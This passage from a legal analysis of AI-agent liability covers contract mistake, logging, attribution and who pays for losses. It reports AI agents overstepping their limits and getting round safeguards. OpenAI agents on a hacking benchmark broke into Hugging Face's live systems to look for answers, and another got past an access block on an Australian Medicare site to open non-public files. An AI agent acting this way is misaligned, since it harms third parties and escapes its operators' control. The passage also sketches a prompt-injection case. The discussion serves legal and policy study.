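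Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that four appeal judges upheld Quoine's liability for reversing the trades. In their view, the traders had been mistaken about how the exchange worked, not about the terms of their trades. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* sets out their test for knowledge. The test is whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the program's offer, and whether he acted to take advantage of this. His knowledge matters from the time of programming until the program makes the contract. The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have recognised a fundamental error.

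Maria's mistake concerns the terms of her contract, so her case is stronger than the traders' on that point. But some homeowners want maintenance plans, so the installer could reasonably think a customer might knowingly accept his offer. The majority's test would probably not help her. The test might help if he charged $2,500 a month for maintenance and relied on careless agents to accept.

The test is also hard to apply to AI agents. The programs in *Quoine* were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. A programmer could in principle predict what they would do. Nobody at the company that supplies Maria's agent chose this offer or knew about her boiler. A judge might instead look at Maria's instructions or at what the agent had processed before it accepted.

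The agency reading could hurt Maria. What a human agent learns while doing a job generally counts as the principal's knowledge. If that rule also applied to software and her agent had processed the maintenance clause, a court might treat Maria as having known about the plan, which would defeat her argument about mistake. UNCITRAL considered a rule on a user's state of mind, which a court might infer from how the system was designed and deployed, but decided to leave the matter to judges.

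### What the installer could have known

Maria's token showed the installer's system that her agent could accept one offer, up to $3,000. This helps her whether the law applies agency rules or treats the agent as a tool. Under agency rules, the token is a reason to believe that the agent had authority up to $3,000 and to doubt that it had authority beyond that. If the agent is a tool, the token is evidence that the installer had reason to suspect a mistake, since he knew that his own terms came to $3,400.

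He could reply that the price was $2,800 and that a limit on an offer normally refers to its price. This is a fair argument, and Maria could have prevented it with a token that counted all future charges toward the limit. He could also argue, less convincingly, that only his booking system read the token. Under UETA, a person can receive an electronic record without anyone being aware of it, and a seller who relies on a token's permission should expect a court to consider its limit too. But courts have not yet settled the separate question of whether a machine's receipt of an agent's token gives the machine's owner reason to know what the token contains.

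Article 8 of the Model Law, which countries may leave out, deals with this kind of dispute more directly. It would stop the installer from relying on the acceptance if Maria could not reasonably have expected it and he knew or should have known that she didn't expect it. UNCITRAL explains that the article covers unexpected results from systems that work as designed, as well as errors and outside interference.

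Maria may have trouble with the first condition. As people hear more about agents that agree to unwanted extras, she will find it harder to claim that she couldn't have expected hers to do the same. Information about how the agent works may also count, although it needn't be decisive if she couldn't readily understand it. In their discussions, the drafters also described unexpected actions as ones that would have made the party refuse the contract or accept it only on fundamentally different terms. It is debatable whether a $600 plan on a $2,800 job meets that description.

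### Correcting the mistake or cancelling

Section 10 of UETA lets an individual undo an error made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual has to report the error promptly and take reasonable steps to return anything received, without having benefited from it. The parties can't exclude this right by agreement.

The section wouldn't help Maria, because the drafters limited it to errors made by people and she has already had the benefit of the boiler. If her agent made the error, general rules such as the law of mistake apply instead. The section could even protect the installer from her. If he typed $280 instead of $2,800 in a message to her agent, he would be the individual dealing with a machine. He might be able to cancel if the agent accepted immediately without letting him correct the price.

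Maria may have stronger rights in Europe. European Union law generally gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from a contract made at a distance, with exceptions such as urgent repairs the consumer requested. A seller also needs the consumer's express consent to any payment beyond the main price, and a pre-ticked box doesn't count. It is unclear whether her agent's acceptance would count as her express consent. The United States has no general federal right to cancel an online purchase, though some states let homeowners cancel certain home-improvement contracts within a few days.

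The Model Law leaves consumer protection in place, and E-SIGN preserves requirements to give consumers information. If another law requires the installer to give Maria information in writing, he can provide it electronically only if she has agreed. She must give or confirm that consent in a way that reasonably shows she can open the electronic documents. Her agent's ability to open a file is poor evidence that Maria can. But under E-SIGN, a missing confirmation of this kind doesn't by itself make the contract unenforceable. Maria would have grounds to complain about how the installer informed her, but she would need another reason to get out of the plan.

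### What Maria probably owes

The table assumes American law, a single contract for the boiler and maintenance, and an agent that exceeded its actual authority. If a court cancelled the whole contract, Maria would probably still have to pay a fair price for the boiler she is using, assumed here to be about $2,800.

| What happened | If the agent is her tool | If agency rules apply by analogy | How settled |
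|---|---|---|---|
| The page clearly listed the plan, and the installer had no sign of a limit. | $3,400 | $3,400 if Maria's own conduct suggested the agent could accept such a deal. Otherwise about $2,800. | A prediction. The tool result follows the official comments more closely. |
| His system received a token limited to $3,000. | About $2,800 if a court finds that he had reason to know of her mistake | Probably about $2,800 | A prediction that depends on what the limit covers |
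| The token said that all future charges count toward the limit. | Probably about $2,800 | About $2,800 | Still a prediction, but a safer one |
| The site hid the plan where an ordinary buyer wouldn't see it. | Probably about $2,800 | Probably about $2,800 | Fairly settled for human buyers, but not if an agent read the hidden text |
| Maria read the invoice and paid the monthly charge for a year without objecting. | Probably $3,400 | $3,400 through ratification | Fairly settled |

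Maria's case is closest to the second row, where she should have to pay for the boiler but not the maintenance plan. The installer wrote the terms and knew their full cost, and his system had received a limit below that amount. He could easily have asked her about the plan before ordering the boiler.

Few people would go to court over $600, and a small-claims ruling wouldn't bind other courts. Moffatt's claim was for only $880. A binding ruling is more likely to come from a case in which an agent commits a company to a much larger sum. The judge may be less sympathetic to a company with its own lawyers than to Maria.

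## Tracing harm and deciding who pays

If a court cancels the maintenance plan, the installer loses $600 in expected payments; otherwise, Maria has to pay them. Whoever loses might try to recover the money from the company that supplies Maria's agent or the one that runs the second agent, but would first have to prove what each agent did.

### Which records show who did what

Several companies hold parts of the evidence, and none of them can see all of it.

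| Who keeps the record | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of Maria's agent | Her instruction, the agent's actions and any approval she gave | What the second agent did before it reported back |
| Developer of the model | The text that went into and out of the model, with the time and the account | What happened outside the model |
| Operator of the second agent | Its searches, the offers it found and how it ranked them | What Maria originally asked for |
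| Installer | The terms his system sent, the token it received and the acceptance | Why the agent accepted |

A signed token can link some of these records because it names Maria and her agent, but it doesn't show which step led to the maintenance plan, so an investigator has to match the records by time and content. Suppose the supplier's and installer's logs both show that the full terms reached the agent at 10:04, a minute before it accepted. The match is convincing because the supplier and the installer have opposing interests and neither controls the other's log.

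Maria could ask her agent why it accepted, but the model would generate its answer afterwards from whatever text it still has, so the answer might not give the real reason. Running the job again may not reveal the reason either. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop discussed how AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce.

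A log that ordinary software writes while the agent works is better evidence than the agent's own account, provided the agent can't edit it. The receiving system's log is better still on some points, because the agent and its supplier normally have no access to it. For example, the installer's log could show whether the agent opened the page with the maintenance terms. But the installer could alter his own log, so it carries more weight if someone else has a matching copy.

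Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, did this kind of matching after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. It recovered logs from another service the agents had used and compared them with its own platform's records. Its reconstruction, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

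On 16 October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent goes outside its instructions. According to a law firm's summary in the National Law Review, the practices include keeping tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs that also record the actions a system refused. People should verify the key facts, and any model that helps them should come from a different family than the one under investigation. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents, but companies that deploy agents can also use them.

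Under the agencies' narrow definition, an incident must involve "uninstructed" actions, and an action counts as instructed if hostile text led the agent to take it. If a web page tricked Maria's agent into ordering a $9,000 heat pump, the order wouldn't count as an incident, although she would need the same logs to prove what had happened.

Detailed logs also expose private information. Maria's would contain her address, her budget and perhaps the mornings when she is out. Participants in the NIST workshop recognised this tension between detailed logging and privacy, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI, but it hasn't set a deadline.

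### Tracing an unknown agent to its owner

The installer has Maria's name, but someone who receives threatening messages from an unknown agent may not know who operates it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls the task of finding the operator "agent attribution". The victim can see what the agent did but not whose account it used. The vendor, which hosts the model, has the account records but can't tell which of its many sessions caused the harm.

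Their protocol brings these two kinds of knowledge together:

1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive marker where the agent will read it. This could be an unusual reference number in a support message.
2. It notes when the agent read the marker, then sends the marker and a narrow time window to the vendors.
3. Each vendor searches its own logs for sessions that contain the marker.
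4. A vendor that finds a match can warn or suspend the account holder, or give the details to investigators through a legal process.

Operators don't have to register their agents in advance, and the body that makes the request never sees unrelated conversations. The marker can be any text in the agent's input that is unique within the time window. The installer's offer number might therefore be enough to find the session in which the agent accepted his offer, if the vendor still had the log.

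Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol on synthetic conversations, ordinary web pages and security exercises. An exact search found every reference code they had planted in a conversation, if the operator did not try to hide. Codes in web pages sometimes disappeared because agents often strip or summarise a page before the model reads it.

An operator who wants to hide can have all incoming text rewritten, which destroys a reference code. To get around this, the researchers planted combinations of broader features, such as a caller's mood and way of talking. With five features, they found about 96% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of the others. For web pages, the figures were 97% and 10.6%. When the operator knew the list of possible features and rewrote any it found, the researchers found only 19% of the marked conversations but still found 94% of the marked web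 pages.

Even a low rate of false matches is a problem for a large vendor. If 10,000 other conversations were active in the time window, a 1.5% rate would produce about 150 false matches. A stricter setting with nine features reduced the rate to 0.2%, which would mean 20 false matches in this example, but it missed about a fifth of the marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues intend the results as a list for people to review. A match might justify asking a vendor to preserve its logs, but on its own it would be weak evidence in court.

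The protocol also works only if the vendor is honest and keeps logs, and it can't trace an agent whose owner runs the model on his own machines. Finding an account doesn't prove that its owner authorised the act.

### Two intrusions in 2026

OpenAI's agents caused two well-documented incidents last summer. OpenAI had developed the models and was running them for its own purposes, so it couldn't blame a customer. That makes both incidents simpler than Maria's case.

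In July, OpenAI was testing several models on a difficult benchmark of hacking skills. OpenAI (2026) said in its first account that it had turned off the filters that normally block hacking. It had meant to limit the agents' network access to installing software packages. The agents had authority to attack the benchmark's practice targets, but they also entered Hugging Face's live systems to look for the answers.

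Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an autonomous agent system but didn't identify the system's owner. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to the agents' activity, and OpenAI connected it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI notified the company and announced its own involvement on 21 July. Hugging Face had therefore been investigating for at least four days without knowing who was responsible.

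By then Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the Republican senator Josh Hawley cited the incident as a reason to hold developers liable for their products (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

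The other intrusion happened a month earlier, but nobody noticed it at the time. OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine, so it consulted a website where the Australian government publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance programme. When the site blocked its access to some information, the agent got around the block and opened files that weren't public. Nobody had given it permission, and OpenAI couldn't have, because the files belonged to the government.

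Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in parliament. The intrusion took place early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI didn't email the responsible agency, Services Australia, until 10 September, at least 29 days after finding the intrusion and 83 days after it happened. The email went to a public inbox for security tips, where staff first saw it the following afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about the intrusion nine days after the email.

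OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. The government still set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the government warned of legal consequences. The incident has also strengthened the government's case for introducing AI safety legislation in 2027.

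The receiving system's log is only useful if someone checks it. The victim's monitoring caught the July intrusion, but only OpenAI's records revealed the June one. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the Australian investigation will also examine why the government's own systems missed the June intrusion.

Under the October practices, organisations should notify everyone whose systems an agent has compromised and share timelines and transcripts with them. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance still leaves victims dangerously exposed. He co-founded a security company and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the Medicare dates support his argument. Under voluntary rules, the developer largely decides when victims learn of an intrusion, and until they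 do, they can't preserve their logs or start a claim.

### Who could be liable, and on what grounds

Four kinds of party might have to pay when an agent causes a loss. The user is Maria, the deployer is the company that supplies her agent, and the developer is the company that trained the agent's model. A tool provider runs a service the agent relies on, such as a database of boiler prices.

| Ground | User | Deployer | Developer | Tool provider |
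|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Gave a careless instruction or ignored a warning | Left out a reasonable check | Did too little testing or had weak safeguards | Supplied careless data or an unsafe service |
| Product liability | Normally not liable | Sold a defective agent | Made a defective component | Made a defective component |
| Liability for another's acts | Depends on whether courts apply agency rules to software | Answers for its employees, and perhaps for work it takes over from a client | Mostly answers for its employees | Mostly answers for its employees |

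Statutes can add further grounds or remove a defence.

**Negligence.** A claimant has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell short of a reasonable standard and so caused a loss that the law recognises. A formula from a 1947 American case about a barge compares the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of harm, *P*, and the size of the loss, *L*. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

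*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose one offer in 100 hides a $600 maintenance plan, and the deployer could catch these plans with a check that costs five cents per offer. The expected loss is $6 per offer, so leaving out the check looks careless.

Maria might still lose. American courts often refuse to award damages for negligence if the only loss is financial, as hers is. She would probably have to rely on her contract with the deployer or on consumer law.

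When an agent causes harm, a defendant can also argue that nobody could have foreseen what the software would do. OpenAI would have trouble arguing this about the Hugging Face breach. By its own account, an internal team saw an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, and OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July before resuming the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. A claimant would use these facts as evidence of negligence, though a court need not accept them as proof. They also make it harder for any developer to argue that the next intrusion was unforeseeable.

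The October practices may affect this too. The agencies say the practices aren't legal guidance, but the law firm that summarised them expects courts to use them as a benchmark for reasonable care.

**Product liability.** The maker of a defective product can be liable to people the product injures, even if the maker was careful. American courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, to go ahead. Even if an agent counts as a product, an agent that misreads one contract in a thousand isn't necessarily defective, since no agent is perfect. A court would probably ask whether a safer design was feasible.

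The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date. Older products remain under rules from 1985.

The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. If the claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A company that has lost its agent's logs could therefore lose the case because it can't produce them.

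But the directive compensates only individuals, and only for injury, property damage and the loss of data they don't use professionally. It wouldn't cover Maria's $600. It wouldn't have helped Hugging Face or the Australian government even if the intrusions had taken place in Europe, because neither is an individual.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and sometimes presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Fault claims still depend on each country's rules of proof.

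**Liability for another's acts.** Employers are liable for their employees' mistakes at work, and principals for some acts of human agents. The law is unsettled on whether similar rules apply to software, but they can apply to the company that supplies it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software. He claimed the software had rejected him because of his race, age and disabilities.

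In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly given it the task of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither order decided whether Workday had discriminated.

The "agent" in *Mobley* is a company, not software. The case matters because a person who had no contract with the supplier could sue it directly. But the theory rests on employment statutes that expressly cover an employer's agents, and Maria has no comparable statute to use against the operator of the second agent.

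California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it or that others were also at fault. If Maria's agent overwhelmed the installer's website with requests, she couldn't escape liability by saying that the agent had acted on its own, but the installer would still have to prove that she was careless.

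The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, fits the two intrusions poorly. It generally applies only when someone enters a computer system knowingly or intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended either intrusion. It also excludes civil claims for negligently designed software.

On 1 October 2026, Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would extend this law. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill covers operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions when they knew or had reason to know that their agent could hack.

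The bill is milder than Hawley's comparison with manufacturers suggests, because it requires proof of recklessness or missing safeguards, not just a faulty product. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes him describing the same limit, that companies should pay if they design agents "in a reckless fashion". The bill also covers only hacking, so it would not apply to the maintenance plan. It was still pending in early November.

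Other proposals would cover more than hacking. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) describes a House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Senate negotiators have discussed both requiring developers to show that they take reasonable care and blocking some state laws on AI risks, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). President Trump has suggested that he wouldn't sign a bill with new rules for AI.

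### Three agents and one loss

Suppose the installer needs to know whether Maria's pipes can withstand the pressure of a new boiler. The second agent misreads a photo and reports that the pipes are new. Maria's agent has an old survey that contradicts this, but it passes on the report without comparing the two. The installer's booking agent, which a third company runs, then cancels an inspection because the form is complete. A pipe bursts, and the water ruins $12,000 of flooring in the house next door.

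The neighbour has no contract with any of the three companies. Any one of them could have prevented the flood by getting its own step right, so each error is a cause of the damage. Suppose a court finds all three companies careless and divides the fault 50% to the deployer of Maria's agent, 30% to the operator of the second agent and 20% to the booking company. (This leaves out Maria and the installer, who might also bear some of the blame.)

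How much the neighbour receives then depends on how the law divides liability. Under several liability, each company owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full amount from any one of them, and that company has to recover the others' shares from them.

| Situation | Deployer pays | Second agent's operator pays | Booking company pays | Neighbour receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
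| All three can pay | $6,000 | $3,600 | $2,400 | $12,000 |
| Several liability, deployer bankrupt | $0 | $3,600 | $2,400 | $6,000 |
| Joint and several liability, deployer bankrupt | $0 | $7,200 | $4,800 | $12,000 |

California applies joint and several liability to financial losses such as repair costs, and the new EU directive applies it to companies liable for the same damage. Many American states use several liability or a mixture of the two.

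The liability rule also affects how much the neighbour has to prove. Under joint and several liability, a strong case against one company that can pay is enough. Under several liability, she needs evidence against all three to be sure of full compensation. If each company keeps usable logs in nine cases out of ten, and their failures are independent, all three have usable logs in about 73% of cases (0.9³). AB 316 would stop the companies from using their agents' autonomy as a defence, but each could still argue that the others were at fault.

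### Losses that contracts move

Companies often agree in advance how to divide a loss. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large AI provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The law firm points out that the Accountability Act would instead move liability towards the companies that build agents.

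Such a term doesn't bind the neighbour, because she never agreed to it. If the second agent's operator has promised to reimburse the deployer, she can still sue the deployer for its $6,000 share. The deployer then recovers that amount from the operator, whose total bill rises from $3,600 to $9,600.

The promise, made in a contract she has never seen, can still cost her money if the operator is a start-up with only $5,000. Under several liability, the operator could have paid her the $3,600 in full, but the promise means it also owes the deployer $6,000. If a bankruptcy court divides the $5,000 in proportion to these debts, she gets $1,875, which is $1,725 less than she is owed.

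These terms can also make future accidents more likely, since a company that expects its customers to reimburse it has less reason to improve its agent. And a customer who has accepted sole responsibility may not be able to find out what went wrong if the provider controls the logs. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in the NIST workshop wanted stronger contract provisions on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities. If contracts also required vendors to preserve and share logs, that would help victims, even though victims aren't parties to the contracts.

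Maria has less protection than her neighbour because she did accept the deployer's terms. The EU directive prohibits companies from using a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person, but it doesn't cover her kind of loss. Software contracts commonly cap what the supplier owes at the fees the customer has paid over the past year. If Maria pays $20 a month for her agent and a court upholds such a cap, she can recover at most $240 of the $600, even if the deployer admits that its agent should have refused the plan.

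## How complete the law is and how it could be completed

Maria could win against the deployer and still be $360 short if the cap in her contract is enforceable. When someone loses money through an agent, their claim depends on the answers to seven questions, and an unfavorable answer to any of them can defeat it.

The table gives answers for an ordinary consumer purchase in the United States, the European Union and Singapore, where the courts decided *Quoine*. "Settled" means a lawyer could predict the answer, "contested" means rules exist but lawyers disagree about how they apply to agents, and "unanswered" means no statute or leading case deals with the point. These labels are judgement calls, and a specialist might change some of them.

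| Question | United States | European Union | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does the agreement bind? | Contested. Probably the user, but no court has ruled on an agent that exceeded its instructions. | Contested. Each country applies its own contract law. | Contested. Software can make contracts, but *Quoine* dealt with predictable programs. |
| Who has to pay for harm? | Contested. Courts disagree about whether software is a product. | Settled for injury and property damage from defective products. Contested for financial loss. | Contested. Claimants rely mostly on contract and negligence. |
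| What standard of care applies? | Unanswered. Courts require reasonable care but haven't said what it means for agents. | Unanswered, apart from specific duties under the AI Act. | Unanswered, for the same reason as in the US. |
| What evidence counts? | Contested. Courts accept computer records, but no general rule makes companies keep an agent's logs. | Settled for products under the new directive. Contested elsewhere. | Contested. Courts can presume that a working device made an accurate record, but the record may not show why an agent acted. |
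| Which country's law governs? | Contested. Contracts often choose a law. Otherwise, states use different tests. | Settled if the seller targets the buyer's country. Contested if it doesn't. | Settled if the contract chooses a law. Contested for harm to outsiders. |
| Who can enforce the rules? | Settled. The injured party, federal agencies and state attorneys general. | Settled. The injured party, national authorities and approved consumer groups. | Settled. The injured party, and a public watchdog against unfair traders. |
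| Can the victim recover the loss? | Contested. Negligence law often excludes purely financial loss, and contracts cap damages. | Contested. The new directive excludes losses like Maria's, and national rules differ. | Contested. A small-claims tribunal is available, but foreign or insolvent companies may not pay. |

An agent can also change which country's law protects its user without the user noticing. European consumers usually keep the protection of their home country's law when they buy from a seller who targets that country. If an agent searches the whole web for a boiler, it may choose a slightly cheaper one from a seller who doesn't target that country, and the consumer could lose this protection.

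The standard of care is the least developed answer in all three places. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal to call an AI system's behaviour unreasonable if it causes injury more often than people and AI systems combined do in the same activity. Maria's agent would fail this test if 6% of its purchases included an unwanted plan, compared with 4% of all boiler purchases. But nobody collects such figures. The proceedings also cite research in which jurors cared more about how common a precaution was than about its cost and effectiveness, and language models showed the same bias. Few precautions are common in a new industry, so a jury might excuse a company for leaving out a cheap one.

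### Why no law can be complete

Pistor and Xu (2003), in *Incomplete Law*, call a law complete if it states every relevant application so clearly that courts can enforce it literally once they have the evidence. They argue that no general law can do this. They borrow the idea from the economics of incomplete contracts, but think the problem is worse for law because a statute covers more people and situations than a contract and usually lasts longer.

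A law can be incomplete because it names an outcome but not the acts that lead to it. Negligence law, for example, makes people pay for careless damage without listing the acts that count as careless. A law can also be incomplete because it names specific acts and misses others that do the same harm. In the late nineteenth century, some German households connected themselves to power lines without paying. The supreme court acquitted them because electricity wasn't a "thing" under the law of theft. The judges refused to stretch a criminal law by analogy, so the legislature added a new offence in 1900. The American rule on correcting errors in electronic transactions has a similar gap for mistakes made by agents.

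Legislators could write more complete laws if each law covered a single case. In the nineteenth century, some American states passed a separate act for each new company. Each act could be precise, but it helped only one company, and the process was slow and open to lobbying. Delaware eventually banned the practice in its constitution.

Because gaps in the law will remain, it matters who may fill them. Pistor and Xu use the term "residual lawmaking power" for the power to interpret a law, adapt it and extend it to new cases. Courts mostly use this power after harm has occurred, and only when someone brings a case. Regulators can watch a market, change the rules as it develops and stop an act before it does damage. But they cost money even when nothing goes wrong, and they can forbid useful activities.

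Pistor and Xu conclude that regulators do better than courts when lawmakers can describe the risky acts in standard terms and those acts could harm many outsiders. Their examples include medicines and financial markets. Courts do better with the duties that company directors owe their shareholders, because directors can breach them in countless ways and the harm usually stays within one company.

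By this test, Maria's dispute belongs in court. Unwanted extras take too many forms to list, and most of the harm falls on the people who made the deal. Rules about keeping logs, revoking credentials and warning the victims of an intrusion are easier to standardise, and breaking them can hurt many outsiders. A regulator could set a deadline for such warnings, whereas a court could only decide afterwards whether the 29 days OpenAI took were too long.

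The demand for complete law is therefore reasonable only in a weaker form, because nobody can write a statute that settles in advance whether a $3,000 limit covers a maintenance plan. People can reasonably ask that someone has the power to decide such cases, that enough of them reach that person, and that the decisions come in time to matter. An "unanswered" entry in the table is tolerable if a court will soon have to answer it, but much worse if the losses are so small that nobody will ever sue.

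In their theory, Pistor and Xu assume that legislatures, courts and regulators all try to serve the public, and they set aside the risk that an industry captures its regulator. That risk is hard to ignore with AI agents, because a few large companies know far more about them than any public body does.

### Whether existing law is already enough

Many lawyers would say that the law is nearly complete, because some person or company always puts an agent to work, for example by connecting it to Maria's credit card. Courts have long held people responsible for harm caused by their employees, dogs and delivery vans. The tribunal in *Moffatt* needed no AI statute to hold Air Canada responsible for its chatbot.

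The older rules also fit AI agents fairly well. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, points to the Restatement's rule that principals are liable for harm caused by their own negligence in selecting, training, supervising or keeping an agent. A company can likewise choose an unsuitable AI agent, set it up badly, fail to check its work or keep using it after a serious mistake. Kolt doesn't claim that agency law applies directly to software, but a court could reach much the same result through ordinary negligence.

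Broad rules also last longer as technology changes. The standard of "reasonable care" still applies after railways, cars and computers, while a statute written for chatbots in 2023 might have needed rewriting for agents by 2025. A special regime for agents would also lead to disputes over which programs it covers. At the workshop, some participants thought that rules adapted from employers' and companies' liability could give private deployers adequate incentives. Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, also think that existing technical and legal controls can be enough, provided developers keep improving how they train models.

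This argument is convincing when the loss is large and the deployer is known, solvent and in the same country as the victim, but it is weaker in other cases.

Suppose Maria has a 60% chance of recovering her $600, and a claim would cost her $375 in fees and time. On average she would recover $360, so suing would leave her $15 worse off. If 10,000 customers had the same problem, they would lose $6 million in total, and none would have a reason to sue alone. Existing law addresses this through group claims and consumer agencies. But many American consumer contracts require individual arbitration, which can block a group claim, and an agency has to decide that maintenance plans deserve its attention.

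If the deployer can't be traced, knowing that one exists doesn't help the victim. A new liability rule wouldn't help either, since it would also need a defendant. These victims need better records and ways to search them.

A deployer that couldn't pay for the harm its agent might cause also has less reason to prevent it. Pistor and Xu cite Steven Shavell's point that liability encourages care as long as the harm is smaller than the assets of whoever caused it. Suppose a company with $50,000 runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss, and a $2,000 precaution would remove the risk. The precaution would prevent $10,000 of expected harm, but it would save the company only $500 on average, because the company can lose at most $50,000. The company therefore has a financial reason not to take the precaution.

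A chain that crosses borders adds another cost. If the second agent's operator is in Estonia, an American court might award Maria $600, but she might then need an Estonian court to make the operator pay. EU countries enforce one another's judgments almost automatically, but they have no such arrangement with the United States. Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* that agent businesses could move to wherever liability rules suit them.

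Existing law is therefore a good guide to who should answer for an agent, but it often provides no way to find them or make them pay. A good test of most of the proposals below is whether they help with these four cases.

### Wider duties and loyal software

Principals control human agents by offering rewards, watching their work and punishing failure, but according to Kolt, none of these methods transfers easily to software. Developers could try to build agents that value their own money or freedom, so that penalties would matter to them, but Kolt warns that such agents might compete with their principals for money or resist being switched off. He proposes three principles instead.

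**Inclusivity** means that an agent should consider other people's interests as well as its user's. An agent that serves only Maria might mislead the installer or overwhelm him with requests. But Maria wants an agent that takes her side, and a supplier could excuse a hidden commission by saying that it had balanced her interests against the installer's. Kolt leaves open whose interests should count and how much, so inclusivity is more a question for lawmakers than a rule they could enforce.

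**Visibility** includes labelling agents, logging what they do, monitoring them as they work and giving outside auditors access to the underlying models. This would help most with agents that can't be traced. But monitoring raises the same privacy problem as detailed logs, and someone still has to act on the results. Kolt thinks other AI agents might do the monitoring, though they could fail in the same ways.

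Kolt's main point about **liability** is that it shouldn't depend only on how much control a company exercised, because a company could then reduce its liability by supervising its agents less. He would look instead at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. These tests can point to different companies. For example, the second agent's operator might have been able to prevent a bad search cheaply but be unable to pay for the harm, while the model's developer could easily pay but never saw the search. Kolt also notes that a stricter standard for specialised agents could discourage large, careful developers from building them.

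Desai and Riedl would use agency law differently, as a list of harms that software should prevent. Developers can build a program that always discloses information, which no human agent reliably does, and websites can enforce the limits in the program's token.

In an example of disloyalty from *AI Agents and the Law*, a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 but buys it from another seller at $450 because the agent's supplier has a deal with that seller. The price is within the limit, so the user may never learn that she overpaid. Riedl and Desai would add loyalty, and disclosure of whom the agent represents, to the training that now aims for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. A human agent who hides whom he represents can become personally bound by the contract, which gives him a reason to disclose it, but software has no such reason.

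Prevention by design is especially valuable for small losses, since Maria doesn't have to sue over a commission her agent refused. But the company that would build in this loyalty also earns the commission, so the proposal needs a legal duty to back it. Workshop participants overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots meet the traditional conditions for imposing duties of loyalty and care like those of a lawyer or trustee. O'Keefe and colleagues see this as a strong but not conclusive case for placing such duties on the companies that develop and provide AI systems.

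### Registers, insurance and legal personality

A public register could require each agent to be linked to a company that answers for it, and a regulator could suspend an operator with a bad record. Chaffer and colleagues compare this to the tracking system that identifies ships as they move between countries.

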